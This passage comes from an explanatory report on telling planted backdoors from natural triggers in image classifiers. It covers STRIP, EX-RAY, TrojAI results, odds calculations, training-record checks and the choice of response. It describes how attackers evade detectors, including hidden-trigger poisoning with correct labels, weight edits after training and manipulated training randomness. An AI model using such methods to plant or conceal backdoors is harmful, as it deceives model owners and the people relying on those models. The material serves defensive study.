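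Tao and colleagues also showed that some protections against planted triggers hardly work against natural ones. STRIP, for example, checks incoming pictures while the model is in use. It blends each picture with many clean ones and rejects it if the model's answer stays unusually stable, since a planted trigger tends to dominate the blend. Tao and colleagues set STRIP to reject 1% of clean pictures and tried it on 20 clean ImageNet models. It accepted fewer than 20% of pictures with universal patches on only four models, and fewer than 20% of those with class-specific patches on only one. They suggest that natural triggers consist of ordinary learned features, which the features of the other pictures obscure in the blend. A natural trigger may therefore be harder to stop in use than a planted one.

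They conclude that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted backdoors, which goes too far as a general claim. Their search for natural triggers needs the model's weights, but someone who planted a backdoor can use it even if the model is later kept secret. That attacker can also choose in advance an inconspicuous object that works in rain or at an angle, whereas a natural trigger's form depends on what the model happens to have learned. These advantages matter little when the model is public and the attacker can edit image files, so the claim is about right in that case.

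In TrojAI's Round 11, the patches that most resembled planted triggers worked less reliably on clean models. Reese and colleagues therefore regard natural triggers as real but weaker than planted ones, and they consider the competition's division into clean and poisoned models sound. The division would be sound even if natural triggers were just as strong, because it is based on whether the organisers poisoned each model.

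The report's further conclusion, that natural triggers did not seem to interfere with the competition's metrics, is less secure. Filtering them out in round 2 considerably raised the AUC of ABS on the hidden test set, so they had evidently been lowering at least one team's score. The report is also somewhat inconsistent about how natural triggers relate to planted ones. Its executive summary describes natural trojans as potentially exploitable just like planted ones, and as making it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one, while the chapter on Round 11 treats planted triggers as effectively a different class of attack.

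Most of this dispute disappears if scanners report the trigger they found instead of declaring the model poisoned. A report that a model has a trigger of 450 pixels that works on 94% of pictures can be true of a clean model, and it is useful to the model's owner. Liu and colleagues are right that calling such a model poisoned is an error, and Tao and colleagues are right that the trigger report is a warning. The remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns how strong natural triggers are under realistic conditions. Neither the digital patches on downloaded models nor the Round 11 traffic signs settle that for other models.

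### Checks that change the probability

A user with a flagged model can collect more evidence before deciding. Each result multiplies the odds of tampering by the rate at which planted triggers give that result divided by the rate at which natural ones do. If the chance of tampering starts at 1%, an alarm that survives EX-RAY raises the odds to about 1 to 5. Another result that is five times as common for planted triggers would make tampering about as likely as not. Reaching a 95% chance would take a factor of about 90 instead of five.

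Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the checks are independent for models with the same history. For instance, if two tests both measure resemblance to the target class, multiplying their ratios largely counts the same evidence twice.

Resemblance to the target class is the only check with measured rates for both poisoned and clean models. Among the round 2 models that ABS had flagged, 78% of the poisoned ones and 9% of the clean ones were still flagged after EX-RAY, a ratio of about 9. In the round 4 polygon test, the ratio was only about 5. It would be even lower against an attacker who builds the trigger from the target's own features. Liu and colleagues trained a poisoned network to represent triggered pictures much like pictures of the target class. At one setting, detecting that network meant also flagging 65% of clean models, although the attack cut the network's accuracy from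 89% to 82%.

A trigger that fails on fresh pictures is not evidence of a backdoor. A small trigger that works almost every time, under varied lighting and in varied positions, suggests that an attacker planted it, at least in models like those of Round 11. This evidence is weaker when the trigger is stamped directly onto small pictures, where natural patches have worked more than 95% of the time. A model whose detected trigger has a modest success rate may still have a backdoor, because attackers can plant unreliable triggers. Reese and colleagues tested this on 12 poisoned language models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The best entries from four teams had separated clean and poisoned models perfectly on the original test set, where triggers were more reliable. With the less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely and was roughly at chance in the worst case.

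If the trigger also works on models that other people trained on separately collected data, it is probably natural, since otherwise someone would have had to poison those models as well. The data must be separate because two honest developers who train on the same poisoned dataset will both end up with the backdoor. Failure to transfer is much weaker evidence that the trigger was planted, because natural triggers found on one type of network can fail on another. Nobody seems to have measured transfer for planted and natural triggers under the same conditions, so there is no ratio to put into the calculation.

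Repairs such as fine-pruning hardly affect natural patches, so a trigger that stops working in a repaired copy of the model is more likely to have been planted than one that still works. Some planted triggers also survive repair.

Training records can come close to settling whether someone planted the trigger. Wrongly labelled pictures that contain the trigger are strong evidence of tampering, while correctly labelled ones point to a shortcut, unless someone selected or altered them on purpose. With the data and enough computing power, an investigator can also retrain the model without the suspicious pictures. If the trigger stops working, the model learned it from those pictures.

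Finding no such pictures is less conclusive. In a hidden-trigger attack, which Liu and colleagues included in their tests, the attacker slightly alters pictures of the target class so that the network processes them like victim pictures with the trigger. The labels stay correct and the trigger never appears in the data. An attacker may also have changed the weights after training, in which case the records describe a different model from the one delivered.

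Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stricter form of record, in which the supplier proves mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. The customer would then not need to detect the backdoor. Since the attack in their paper manipulates only the random numbers used in training, the customer would have to supply these numbers or verify how the supplier drew them. Producing the proof also takes the supplier considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to design the procedure or choose the data.

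### Choosing a response

If the model is exploitable, replacing it with another normally trained model may not help much, because the replacement will probably have natural triggers too. The owner can instead retrain the original against small triggers, as Tao and colleagues did, or avoid relying on a single classifier for decisions in places where strangers can put up stickers. The STRIP results show that any filter for incoming images needs testing on natural triggers.

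Liu and colleagues suggest that a small natural trigger between two classes that look nothing alike may mean that some feature is too common in one class's training pictures. To remove this shortcut, the developer can add pictures that break the connection between the feature and the class, such as cartons without Chinese characters and other objects with them, then retrain and test the trigger again. Retraining is also how the developer can find out whether the suspected shortcut was the cause.

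If there is good evidence of tampering, the user should stop using the model and keep an unaltered copy, because repairing it first could destroy the evidence. The user should also check other models from the same supplier or trained on the same dataset, since the attacker may have tampered with them in the same way. Reese and colleagues warn that existing repair methods cannot guarantee that a backdoor is completely gone, so training a new model on trusted data is safer where possible.

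Usually the evidence will be less clear, and the decision depends on costs. If a clean replacement costs R and keeping a poisoned model would cause an expected loss of B, replacing the model is worthwhile when the probability of tampering is greater than R/B. At a probability of 17%, B must be at least six times R, and at 2.3% it must be at least 43 times R. A hospital might replace a diagnostic model after an unfiltered alarm, while someone sorting holiday photographs could reasonably keep theirs even after a filtered one.
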